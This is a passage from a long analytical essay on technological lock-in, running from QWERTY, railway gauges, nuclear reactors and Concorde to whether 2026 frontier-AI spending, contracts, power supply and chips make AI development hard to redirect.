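Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment did not really include increasing returns in David's sense. In David's account, typists and employers build up skills and equipment over years, which makes switching steadily harder. Participants who can choose again in the next round have no such investment to abandon.

The result was also fragile. *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012) describes a replication that at first produced the same near-perfect move to the better platform. The researchers then raised some of the payoffs participants received while split between the platforms. The better platform was still just as superior, but participants no longer reliably moved to it. A group's ability to escape seems to depend partly on how people fare while the group is divided, which a comparison of the two platforms at full use would miss.

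In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts used a much larger group to test whether the same market would turn out differently if it ran several times. Their 14,341 participants visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", in which participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

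Popular songs became even more popular when visitors could see the download counts, and the top songs differed from world to world. "Lockdown", which ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. This is good evidence that early chance events can determine which of several products of similar quality succeeds. It is weaker evidence about technical standards, because a song does not become more useful when other people download it, and listeners need no retraining to switch to another.

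### When coordination undoes lock-in

The railway companies of the American South had far more to lose than people in a laboratory. They agreed to give up their 5-foot gauge together and chose one of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the standard gauge for trains to run on both. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along most of the roughly 13,000 miles of track.

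In *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, Daniel Gross (2020) used freight records to study the effects of the gauge conversion. Customers' goods were no longer held up at a change of gauge. Railways took a large share of traffic from competing steamships on routes between North and South, but neither freight prices nor total shipments on those routes changed. Gross connects this to a cartel through which the southern railways and steamship lines already fixed prices. The cartel gave the companies a way to organise the conversion and let them keep the gains, whereas competition would probably have forced them to cut prices.

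The railway companies had several advantages that typists lacked. There were few enough of them to negotiate, and they could see that the other gauge worked in the rest of the country. Narrowing a track was also fairly cheap, because the companies could keep the same sleepers.

British coal wagons show how coordination can fail even when the gain is large. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these "silly little bobtailed carriages", many of which belonged to the collieries. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that larger, modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent on the investment. Scott also found that few customers benefited from the convenience of small deliveries, which an earlier study had cited in defence of the small wagons.

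The railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and the law required them to carry the collieries' wagons at fixed rates or pay the owners heavy compensation. The small wagons therefore stayed in use until the government ended the dispute by nationalising both industries after the Second World War. This comes close to third-degree path dependence, although Scott did not work out what it would have cost to change the law sooner. In the American South, the companies that paid for the conversion also kept the profit from it, whereas in Britain much of the profit from better wagons would have gone to the railways rather than the wagon owners.

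## The case for decisive choices

Britain's small coal wagons disappeared because the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Some historians argue that decisions like this regularly redirect technologies. Their best example is the nuclear reactor, because engineers in the 1950s had several designs to choose from and one admiral had unusual influence over which came first.

### The Navy's reactor

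Light-water reactors generate most of the world's nuclear electricity. Ordinary water cools their fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Alternative designs used gas, liquid sodium or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), traces the success of light water largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. When electricity companies began to want reactors, light water had a long lead, and it was entrenched by the time the alternatives were ready.

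Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's programme, at first backed two designs, a water-cooled reactor for the submarine *Nautilus* and a sodium-cooled one for the *Seawolf*. Sodium reacts violently with water, and the *Seawolf*'s steam plant had problems from the start, so Rickover had the submarine's reactor replaced with a water-cooled one. Hughes described him to American Heritage as a radical inventor who had to create his own organisation within the Navy because the existing ones could not adapt to a plan for a nuclear submarine.

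President Eisenhower then wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, the fastest way was for Rickover's team to adapt a reactor design meant for an aircraft carrier. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after construction began. Milton Shaw, who led the team, made his name with light-water reactors. In 1964, as commercial firms were extending the Navy's design, he became director of the government's reactor development division, which put him in charge of public research on rival designs too.

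Public money had also reduced the risk for the first buyers. The government paid most of the cost of Shippingport, and in 1957 Congress capped what a plant's operator would owe after an accident. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had both built reactors for the Navy, sold about a dozen power stations at fixed prices in the mid-1960s and lost heavily on them. They took these early losses in the hope of later profits, as Liebowitz and Margolis expect a technology's owner to do.

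*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) treats the episode as a case of Hughes's technological momentum, and argues that it blocked reactors that were both safer and more economical. Cowan also writes that light water is considered inferior to other designs. This is hard to establish because most alternatives never received comparable investment. Governments that persisted with an alternative had mixed results. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well, but the advanced gas-cooled station that Britain ordered at Dungeness in 1965 produced no electricity until 1983.

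Rickover himself was probably not indispensable either, since another American admiral would probably have chosen light-water reactors eventually. These reactors need enriched uranium because ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons. The United States had large enrichment plants because it had built atomic bombs, while Britain, France and Canada had little or no enriched uranium to spare and began with designs that could run on natural uranium. The Soviet Union, which had enrichment plants and wanted nuclear submarines, developed pressurised-water reactors without Rickover.

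The Navy's programme as a whole has a stronger claim to have been decisive. Without it, American companies would probably have started later, with several designs still in contention, and would have had less to offer customers abroad. France, for example, gave up its own gas-cooled design for American light-water reactors in 1969. But the Navy wanted a submarine engine, and nobody in the programme was trying to settle how the world's power stations would work. Steering has to be deliberate, so a choice can be decisive without counting as steering.

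### The supersonic airliner

The US Congress knew what it was stopping when it ended the supersonic transport programme in 1971. President Kennedy had committed the government to the project in 1963, with public funds covering most of the cost of the prototypes, and Boeing had won the airframe contract. Opponents objected to the cost and to the sonic boom, the loud shock wave an aircraft trails when it flies faster than sound. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise.

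Supporters warned that Britain and France would take the market with Concorde. The House of Representatives still voted against further funding, and the Senate followed in March 1971 by 51 votes to 46. Two months later the House narrowly reversed its vote. By then Boeing had begun to break up its teams, and Boeing said that restarting would cost at least another $500 million. The Senate refused to pay. A decision to cancel a programme can therefore become expensive to reverse, as a decision to build one does, but within weeks rather than years.

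Three senators could have changed the result, so the vote looks like about as clear a decisive choice as we are likely to find. But Britain, France and the Soviet Union carried on, and their experience suggests what would have happened if Congress had too. Only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde, and they flew 14 between 1976 and 2003. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing's aircraft would have had more than twice as many seats as Concorde, which might have helped, but the oil price quadrupled in 1973–74 and airlines would still have struggled to fill a plane that used so much fuel.

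Congress therefore ended a programme and saved a great deal of money, but it probably changed little about how people fly. A defender of decisive choices can fairly reply that politics also limited Concorde's market. In 1973 the US government banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over land. That ban, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles, may have mattered more than the vote in Congress.

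### The Gauge Act of 1846

Parliament is often said to have settled Britain's railway gauge dispute with the Gauge Act. Isambard Kingdom Brunel had built the Great Western Railway from London to Bristol with rails about 7 feet apart, because he expected a broad gauge to allow higher speeds. At Gloucester, where his gauge met Stephenson's, passengers had to change trains and porters had to move all the goods by hand. In 1845 Parliament appointed commissioners, who held trials. Although Brunel's engines ran faster and pulled heavier loads, the commissioners recommended Stephenson's gauge, mainly because Britain had about 1,900 miles of it and only 274 miles of broad gauge.

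The Act required new passenger railways in Great Britain to use Stephenson's gauge, but it let the broad-gauge companies keep their existing lines, and a new line could use another gauge if its own Act of Parliament allowed it. Parliament approved more broad-gauge lines, and the broad-gauge network more than trebled over the next twenty years. The Great Western laid a third rail on many routes so that both kinds of train could use them, and gradually gave up its own gauge as the cost of keeping two rose. Its workers converted the last broad-gauge line in May 1892, 46 years after the Act.

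North America had no general law of this kind but reached much the same result at much the same time, when its southern railways converted in 1886. The American case also shows how little a leader can do against an established network. In January 1863 President Lincoln chose a 5-foot gauge for the planned railway to the Pacific. Within two months Congress overruled him in favour of Stephenson's gauge, which most of the connecting lines already used.

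The Gauge Act stopped the Great Western from taking a purely broad-gauge network into the Midlands and the north, which probably shortened the contest. But Stephenson's gauge already had seven times the mileage of the broad gauge before Parliament acted, and the commissioners chose it for that reason.

### Why path dependence makes some choices matter more

The economists' account of path dependence gives the best theoretical reason to think that some individuals matter enormously, though it is often contrasted with that idea because it explains outcomes by the accumulation of many small adoptions. If a market would reach the same result whatever happened at the start, an early choice affects only how long it takes. Puffert points out that foresight doesn't matter in such a market either, since the result is the same whether or not people predict it. Where increasing returns allow several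 outcomes, both early choices and foresight can have lasting effects.

Increasing returns spread George Stephenson's choice of gauge across most of Europe, but an engineer who preferred a different gauge thirty years later would have had hardly any influence, as Lincoln found. In Arthur's worked example, ten early adoptions were enough to raise a technology's chance of winning from 50 to 74 per cent. The Navy funded light-water reactors when hardly any power reactors existed.

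This is only partly good news for anyone who wants to steer a technology. Stephenson was continuing a local habit, and Rickover was building submarines. The people with the most influence over the outcome were thinking about something else. This may be common, because choices have the most influence early on, when few people expect the technology to matter.

Hughes's account also leaves room for individuals. His system builders included Edison and Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company. In London, the law gave nobody a large enough area to do what Insull did. A system builder therefore needs both ability and a setting in which to use it.

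Lenin had far more power than any utility manager, and he wanted to electrify Russia to provide the material basis for a planned society. But Hughes told American Heritage that the Soviet Union had not become a high-technology society by American standards, and suggested that such a large and varied country was overwhelmingly difficult to organise. In the same interview, he complained that Henry Kissinger would never expect to change a political structure overnight but seemed to think he could change a technological one that fast. Although Hughes filled his books with remarkable individuals, he thought technology rarely changed radically.

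### The open door and the pressure behind it

The historian Alex Roland makes the most general case for choice in *War and Technology* (2016), using the image of the open door. According to Jedlička's summary, Roland argues that no military technology is inevitable and that people can resist the historical forces around it. Weapons are a hard test of this argument because a country that declines a weapon may face an enemy that has it.

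Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed him in 2025. He accepted that technology only opens the door, but said that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His 2015 account of the mechanism behind this remark explains how large patterns in history can look determined even though people make every decision along the way.

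Groups adopt different technologies for local reasons. One of them then uses a new technology in a way that makes it richer or stronger in war. Its neighbours can copy it, or refuse and gradually lose land, trade or people to it. Eventually most of the surviving groups use the technology, whatever their members would have preferred. Suppose that two countries start with equal economies, and that a technology lets one grow by 3 per cent a year while the other refuses it and grows by 1 per cent. After ten years the first economy is only about 22 per cent larger than the second. After seventy years it is almost four times as large, and the first country can afford a much bigger army.

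Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gunmaking under central control and, in his account, paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the country had lost the technology. He overstates the loss, because Japanese gunsmiths kept making matchlocks in small numbers. But Japan did fall far behind the West in weapons and ships, and stayed behind for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships to demand trade, and promised to return with more. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn as much Western industrial technology as it could.

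Both sides can cite this case. Japan refused a military technology for two hundred years, and Roland could call that proof that people can decline to use a technology available to them. Dafoe argues that the refusal lasted only as long as the West left Japan alone. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that Japan could refuse for so long because it was an island, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom to do so.

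### When competition selects

Dafoe's argument applies only when the groups are within reach of each other and competing seriously, and when the technology gives its users a real advantage over those who go without it. The competition must also last long enough to have an effect, which is why, as Dafoe observes, scholars who study centuries usually come closer to determinism than those who study a few people closely.

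Congress could abandon the supersonic airliner without harm because the aircraft gave no advantage to the countries that built one. The Cold War pushed the United States to build a civilian reactor quickly. It did not favour any one design, but the hurry gave an edge to the design that happened to be ready. Competition can therefore make an individual choice more important when it forces people to act before they have compared the options.

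Britain's fragmented electricity supply is another of Dafoe's examples. He says local power systems suited British democracy and survived until the Second World War made their cost excessive. But Parliament had already created a national transmission grid in 1926, and London's local suppliers outlasted the war, so if competition selected against them, it took more than sixty years.

Wiblin raised a harder objection, that nobody in Britain designs a city or chooses a housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined, but argued that leaders anticipate it. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a plane, and governments can likewise imagine losing to a rival and adopt a technology in advance. This is plausible, but as Dafoe acknowledges, it makes the theory hard to test, because a government that buys a technology out of fear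 of its rivals looks much like one that buys it out of a belief in national greatness.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad test this mechanism by comparing technology adoption in periods of strong and weak competition over two centuries. They find that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states, which they attribute to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. This supports Dafoe on the speed of adoption, but it is weaker evidence on whether a country could have adopted a different version of the same technology, which is often the point in dispute.

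Dafoe himself told 80,000 Hours that much depends on the ideas and character of a few people at moments of crisis, and that he joined Google DeepMind partly for this reason, to advise its leaders from inside. He did not say how to recognise such a moment in advance. His view is compatible with his argument about competition if competition removes weak options over decades and individuals choose among those that remain.

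### Collingridge's dilemma

A leader with the power to choose still needs to know which choice to make. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it let engines run at higher compression without knocking. Car makers then designed engines to suit the fuel, and refiners built plants to produce it. Even after scientists had strong evidence that lead harmed children, governments needed decades to remove it because older engines and refineries depended on it. The United States finished only in 1996. The example also shows that early ignorance is rarely complete. Workers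 who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned of a wider danger, but the industry could correctly say that nobody had yet proved harm from exhaust fumes.

Acting early is costly because there are so many possible harms. Suppose a fault would cost £1 million to design out now and £50 million to correct in twenty years. If engineers suspect twenty faults and know that one of them is real, they should fix all twenty, for £20 million. If they suspect a hundred, fixing them all would cost £100 million, so they would do better to wait and pay £50 million to correct the real one. Research that rules out some of the suspected faults therefore makes early action more worthwhile.

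Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct, for instance by preferring technologies that come in small units and take little time to build. A society that follows this advice needs to predict little, but it may give up economies of scale. That loss matters in an industry such as electricity, as London's customers found.

Dafoe finds a similar difficulty in attempts to speed up safer technologies ahead of more dangerous ones. Anyone who tries this must identify two workable paths and foresee where each will lead. Knowing which technology will work next is worth a lot of money, so companies are probably already trying to find out. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, and gives the example of the seat belt. Someone could have invented it before the car, knowing only that people would travel fast and sometimes collide. Protection against such a general danger largely avoids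 Collingridge's dilemma, because it is useful whichever vehicle people adopt.

The table sets these arguments beside the three earlier accounts, with the kind of evidence that would weaken each.

| Account | Who can turn a technology | When | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological momentum | System builders at first, later only people who can change equipment, finance and law together | Mostly before assets, skills and interests build up, or in a crisis | A small group cheaply redirects a mature system against its owners' wishes |
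| Social shaping | Groups with a stake in the design, including users | While they disagree about what it is for, or when one of them reopens the question | The same design wins in places where very different groups had influence |
| Path dependence | Early adopters and those who subsidise them, later anyone who can organise a joint switch | Before lock-in, or when the gain from switching covers its cost | Separate markets with different early events settle on the same technology |
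| Decisive choices | A person or small group with authority over money or law | While real alternatives exist and others will go along with the decision | Similar countries whose leaders chose differently end up in the same place |
| Competitive selection (Dafoe) | Nobody for long, unless rivals agree or cannot reach each other | While competition is weak or the technology gives little advantage | A country refuses a clearly advantageous technology for generations, close to strong rivals, and loses nothing |

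## Whether sunk investment keeps frontier AI on course

If Hughes was right about large systems, the money already invested in data centres should make frontier AI hard to redirect. Companies would keep spending after safety setbacks because they would still have their equipment, staff and contracts. They would direct money at reverse salients, the components that hold back the rest of the system. The suppliers, lenders and governments that depend on expansion would defend it.

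### Money spent, committed and announced

After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, meaning spending on assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Amazon later raised its plan to $220 billion and Alphabet to $195–205 billion. In late October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the four firms' combined plans at $720–740 billion, up from at least $640 billion in January.

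By the end of September the firms had spent over $515 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times figure of $207 billion for the quarter. Most of the difference comes from Amazon's figure, in which Fitzgerald includes finance leases.

The firms have also signed purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy something in later years. These stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects what three of the firms reported for 30 September 2026. Microsoft's filing for that date gives no total.

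| Firm | Purchase commitments | Part due soon | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $213 billion within 12 months | $131 billion |
| Meta | $455 billion | $46 billion in the rest of 2026, $121 billion in 2027 | $356 billion |
| Amazon | $160 billion for property and equipment, $95 billion for energy, software and digital content | $14 billion in the rest of 2026, $64 billion in 2027 (property and equipment only) | $165 billion |

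These figures do not add up to a meaningful total. Where a price or volume can vary, Alphabet counts the maximum it might have to pay on its multi-year contracts, while Meta and Amazon count the minimum. Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel. IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛* reports that Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at five firms, including Oracle, but notes that the firms' figures are hard to compare.

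Figures for growth within one firm are more reliable. A note to Meta's accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), shows that at the end of March the company had $238 billion of contractual commitments and $183 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Their total rose from $421 billion to $810 billion over the next six months.

Announced plans are the weakest evidence of momentum, because a company can often drop a plan without paying anyone. OpenAI's planned spending on computing power reportedly rose from $600 billion to $856 billion. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua. OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so adding its plans to its suppliers' spending counts some of the same machines twice.

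Amazon could cut its building programme a long way without breaking its contracts for property and equipment. It expects to spend meaningfully more in 2027 than in 2026, but those contracts oblige it to pay only $64 billion in 2027, or 29 per cent of its plan for 2026. Meta has less room to cut, because it must pay $121 billion in 2027, compared with planned capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026. However, part of that $121 billion is for rented computing power, which does not count as capital spending.

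### Spending after safety setbacks

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 after safety incidents, but the firms that build most of the data centres barely changed their spending plans. The only cut Fitzgerald records between July and October was $5 billion at Microsoft, which blamed other companies for delivering capacity late. Meta raised the lower end of its spending range. Alphabet and Amazon kept their plans for 2026 and said they would spend more in 2027.

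This fits the first prediction but tests it only weakly. A firm that has ordered servers for 2027 has little reason to cancel them just because one AI developer stops some training for a few weeks. Demand was also strong. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that demand still exceeded supply. A company with so many customers would build more even if it had never built anything, so momentum adds to the explanation only if firms keep building when a newcomer would not start.

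A harder test came from investors in October, when Alphabet's shares had the worst one-day fall in their history, dropping almost 13 per cent and erasing $500 billion of market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter, and Amazon's and Meta's were also negative. Alphabet still said that its capital spending would increase significantly in 2027.

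Rivalry could explain this persistence as well as momentum does. According to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), investors worried both that the firms were overspending and that a firm that spent too little would fall behind. The difference between the two causes would matter if the companies agreed to slow down together, because each would have less reason to fear its rivals but would still owe money to its landlords and suppliers.

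### Electricity as a reverse salient

Memory chips and electricity may each be a reverse salient in AI. Nvidia built up large stocks to secure memory and manufacturing capacity. According to Morgan Stanley figures cited in 赵's *AI资本局*, by January 2026 its inventory and related purchase commitments equalled about 32 per cent of the revenue analysts expected for its next financial year, up from 15 to 20 per cent in the past. Buyers who stock up like this expect shortages, but they also make them worse for everyone else.

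The link between shortage and investment is easier to trace for electricity. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. *Power Couple* (Gui and Dai, 2026) notes that the International Energy Agency expects that figure to more than double by 2030. A firm can lease a building and still have no power for it. According to BTW Media, grid connections for Meta's leases can be delayed, turbines and transformers can arrive late, and opponents can challenge permits.

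Alphabet responded by helping its future power suppliers buy equipment with long delivery times. At the end of 2025 it had guaranteed up to $5.7 billion for these orders, according to a note to its accounts, also titled *Commitments and Contingencies*. It also signed energy contracts lasting three to 26 years, with the last obligations due in 2054. Most require it to pay for a minimum amount whether or not it uses the power, and to pay a substantial fee if it leaves early. Meta has signed clean-energy contracts lasting nine to 25 years.

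Utilities have also invested. Gui and Dai cite reports that they are running coal and gas plants harder, postponing closures, reopening closed plants, and commissioning new gas plants specifically for data centres. The shortage has drawn investment from outside the AI industry and made a search company a guarantor of electrical equipment. The growing systems Hughes described took over parts of their surroundings in a similar way. The investment had not ended the shortage by late October, when The Business Times still reported bottlenecks in data-centre power and advanced chips.

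Texas offered some outside resistance in August 2026 when it paused grid approvals. Such a pause is limited because it holds up projects waiting to connect but doesn't affect data centres already running. A firm with sites in several states can also build elsewhere, though it has to find land and power again. The four firms' combined spending plans barely changed, from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October, so any delay in Texas was too small to show in them. But these national totals would look the same if the firms had moved money from Texas to other states.

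### Groups that depend on expansion

Some suppliers now help to finance their customers. Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. These companies have reason to want Meta to keep building, because they would otherwise lose sales and perhaps part of what they had put at risk. Google has promised to cover about $17 billion of lease payments on data centres that bitcoin miners are developing, according to Morgan Stanley. Lenders to those projects can rely on Google's credit rather than the miners'.

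Governments have become customers. Chatham House cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed $53 billion of contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its three million staff access to chatbots from several developers. Alphabet limited its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, after a staff walkout in 2018, but by 2026 several large technology companies were taking part openly. Successive US administrations have also described dominance in AI as decisive for national power.

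People with a stake in expansion do not always defend it politically, for example by lobbying. The chip makers' support for Meta is good evidence of a commercial defence, because it helps a customer keep buying. The Pentagon's position is less clear, because it needs models that work but could get them without wanting every planned data centre. Supplying a government does not guarantee its goodwill either, as Anthropic found in 2026 in a public stand-off with the White House over the use of its products. The evidence for the third prediction is stronger for suppliers than for governments.

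### How long the assets last

Much of the equipment will lose its value within a few years. Alphabet told investors that about 65 per cent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

| Asset | How long it lasts or binds | Other uses |
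|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking equipment | About six years | Other kinds of computing, until newer machines do it more cheaply |
| Data-centre buildings | Seven to 40 years | Ordinary cloud services, or later servers if the cooling and power suit them |
| Data-centre leases | Up to 30 years at Meta | Subletting, if the landlord allows it |
| Energy contracts | Three to 26 years at Alphabet | Resale of the power, if the contract allows it |
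| Grid connections and power stations | Usually decades | Almost any large user of electricity nearby |

Suppose an AI firm invests $100 in these proportions and writes off the servers evenly over six years and the buildings over 25. After six years, the $65 of servers is worth nothing on its books and the $35 of buildings is worth about $27. The firm has to buy servers again every few years to keep the same computing power, and each time it can decide to spend less. A railway company, by contrast, could keep the same gauge for a century because nothing about the track required a new decision.

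A firm may keep running servers that it would not buy again, just as the owner of an old power station may keep it running. If a server costs $1 an hour to run and another $3 an hour to pay off, and the price customers pay falls from $5 an hour to $2, the firm would stop ordering new servers but keep running the ones it has. A slump would therefore stop expansion well before it stopped people from using AI, and it would make existing models cheaper to run.

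Assets with other uses give their owners less reason to fight for AI. Some Bitcoin miners, who also use a great deal of electricity, are now building data centres for AI, so a power supply can evidently move from one industry to another. Meta has one arrangement for up to $14.7 billion of computing power that costs it less if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. But many of the likely buyers are other AI companies. In a general slump, when Meta would most need the savings, those companies would be cutting back too, so the clause would save it less.

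### What debt and contracts add

Long contracts give the system some of the durability that its servers lack. Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer must pay for a minimum amount of a service whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, gets most of its revenue from such contracts, including one with Microsoft, and borrows against them to build data centres. If Microsoft wanted to leave early, it would have to satisfy CoreWeave, whose lenders are relying on the payments. Morgan Stanley therefore expects little room for renegotiation if demand falls.

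Leases can also outlast the equipment. A firm that leases a building for 30 years and replaces its servers every six years will equip it five times. Some tenants also bear the risk that the property loses value. In a deal with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, Meta guaranteed the property's residual value, promising to make up the difference if it is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends.

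Nikkei put these obligations at $1.65 trillion for five firms in July, according to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*, and reports sometimes treat them all as hidden debt. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, checked the filings and found $821 billion of leases not yet begun and $829 billion of purchase and construction commitments. He counted about $430 billion of actual borrowing separately. The distinction matters for momentum because a supplier that has yet to deliver may accept a fee to cancel, whereas a lender has already handed over the money and wants it back. Leung also warns against treating signed contracts as optional plans.

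The size of these obligations relative to cash flow varies by firm. Morgan Stanley calculated that Oracle's commitments were more than seven times its expected operating cash flow for the next year, while Meta's were about 1.7 times. Meta had about $235 billion of commitments at the time, and more than three times as much by September 2026.

Even a strict contract that fixes how much a company pays lets the company decide how to use the computing power. Alphabet must pay for its minimum electricity whether it trains a more capable model, serves customers with an existing one or tests models for safety. These contracts may therefore be less of an obstacle to changing what developers build than to getting them to buy fewer chips.

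### Carbon lock-in

Economists call it carbon lock-in when infrastructure, rules, skills and past investment keep an economy on fossil fuels. Gui and Dai study whether AI's demand for power could have this effect. In their model, a policymaker first chooses how much renewable capacity to build for AI. A developer then chooses a capability level *x* between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. The energy needed to reach *x* is proportional to *x*^(1+α), so a larger α makes energy use rise more steeply as capability improves.

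The outcome depends on whether the market value of capability grows faster or slower than the energy it needs. Suppose capability *x* earns the developer 10*x*² and the energy for it costs 6*x*, with the frontier at *x* = 1. The developer loses 0.5 at *x* = 0.5 but gains 4 at the frontier, so it builds to the frontier. If energy becomes 50 per cent more expensive, it still does so, because it gains 1 there. If the cost rises to 11*x*, it builds nothing, because it would lose money at every level of capability.

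Now suppose capability earns 10*x* and the energy costs 6*x*². The developer chooses *x* = 0.83, and a 50 per cent rise in energy costs lowers *x* to 0.56. Rising energy costs restrain this developer gradually, whereas the first developer changes nothing until costs rise enough to make it stop altogether.

Gui and Dai think the first case may hold near today's frontier. If so, extra renewable power can support more AI without ending the use of fossil fuels. In one version, which they call the "adaptation trap", climate damage makes AI more valuable for coping with that damage, so developers have more reason to stay at the frontier even on fossil power. In the second case, renewables can lower both costs and emissions, and with enough of them AI can run entirely on clean power.

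The first case also looks very like technological momentum, because the developer carries on through large cost increases, but the developer had invested nothing beforehand. If AI companies carry on despite rising costs, that alone does not show that past investment is the reason. The model covers a single period, so it cannot show what happens to power stations later. A gas-fired power station that a utility builds for today's servers could outlast several generations of them, and the utility would then want other customers.

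Company emissions suggest that buying renewable power has not been enough so far. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite better efficiency and more renewable power. That figure is company-wide, so not all of the increase is due to AI.

### How the spending could stop

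The Great Depression broke the power of EBASCO, Hughes's example of an electricity company with high momentum. AI firms could face a similar shock if their revenue fell or lenders withdrew. Fitzgerald's figures show that the four firms' twelve-month free cash flow has already dropped from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

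A credit squeeze alone might not stop the richest firms. Bank of America estimates that the big data-centre owners could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they could cover. This implies about $1,000 billion of cash from their own operations, so without borrowing they could still spend more than the four firms planned for 2026. Oracle is more exposed because its free cash flow is negative and it does not expect a positive figure until 2028. It hopes that suppliers and customers will pay part of the early cost of its projects. Developers who borrow to build data centres would also be in trouble if lenders withdrew.

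A fall in revenue would be more dangerous because it would reduce the cash that pays for most of the building. The fall could start outside AI. Advertising brought in $82 billion of Alphabet's $128 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and search revenue growth slowed from 17 to 12 per cent. According to Finance.ua, Alphabet's managers acknowledged that its AI answers and Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. If people switch to AI answers faster than Alphabet learns to make money from them, the switch could reduce the revenue that pays for later AI products.

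Existing contracts would slow the decline for longer at Alphabet than at Amazon. Amazon's contracted payments for property and equipment fall from $64 billion in 2027 to $25 billion in 2028, so they would do little to keep construction going after 2027. Alphabet expects to pay most of what it owes under its multi-year contracts by 2031. In a slump, both firms would have reason to look for a customer who could guarantee sales, as IG Farben did when the market for its gasoline collapsed. The Pentagon, which already buys from large technology companies, would be an obvious candidate.

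## Whether AI chips, designs and standards are locked in

A company committed to paying for its data centres can still fill them with different chips or train a different kind of model. How easily it can switch depends on what else it would have to change. David's three conditions for lock-in (the column headings below) hold to very different degrees at different layers of AI.

| Layer | What has to fit together | What grows with use | What is expensive to undo |
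|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Each make of chip and the programs written for it | Shared code and the number of trained programmers | Years of software tuned to one make |
| Model design | The design, the chips and the training software | Published methods and known remedies for faults | Researchers' skills, and chips that suit the design |
| Tool protocols | Each model and each outside tool | The number of tools a model can use | Fairly little, because connecting programs are usually short |
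| Customers' choice of model | The model and the customer's own software | Add-ons, advice and staff who know the product | Tests, instructions and habits that suit one model |

### Chips and their software

Researchers had most of the methods behind today's neural networks decades before they had chips that could run them well. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her essay combines a history with an argument about what chip makers were doing at the time.

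Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's weights, dates from 1963, and researchers had reinvented it twice by 1988. Training a network mostly means multiplying big tables of numbers, which is much faster on a chip that does many multiplications at once. But an ordinary processor, or CPU, handles instructions one after another and fetches data from memory through a single channel. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s, but most were better suited to the logic programs that AI researchers then preferred.

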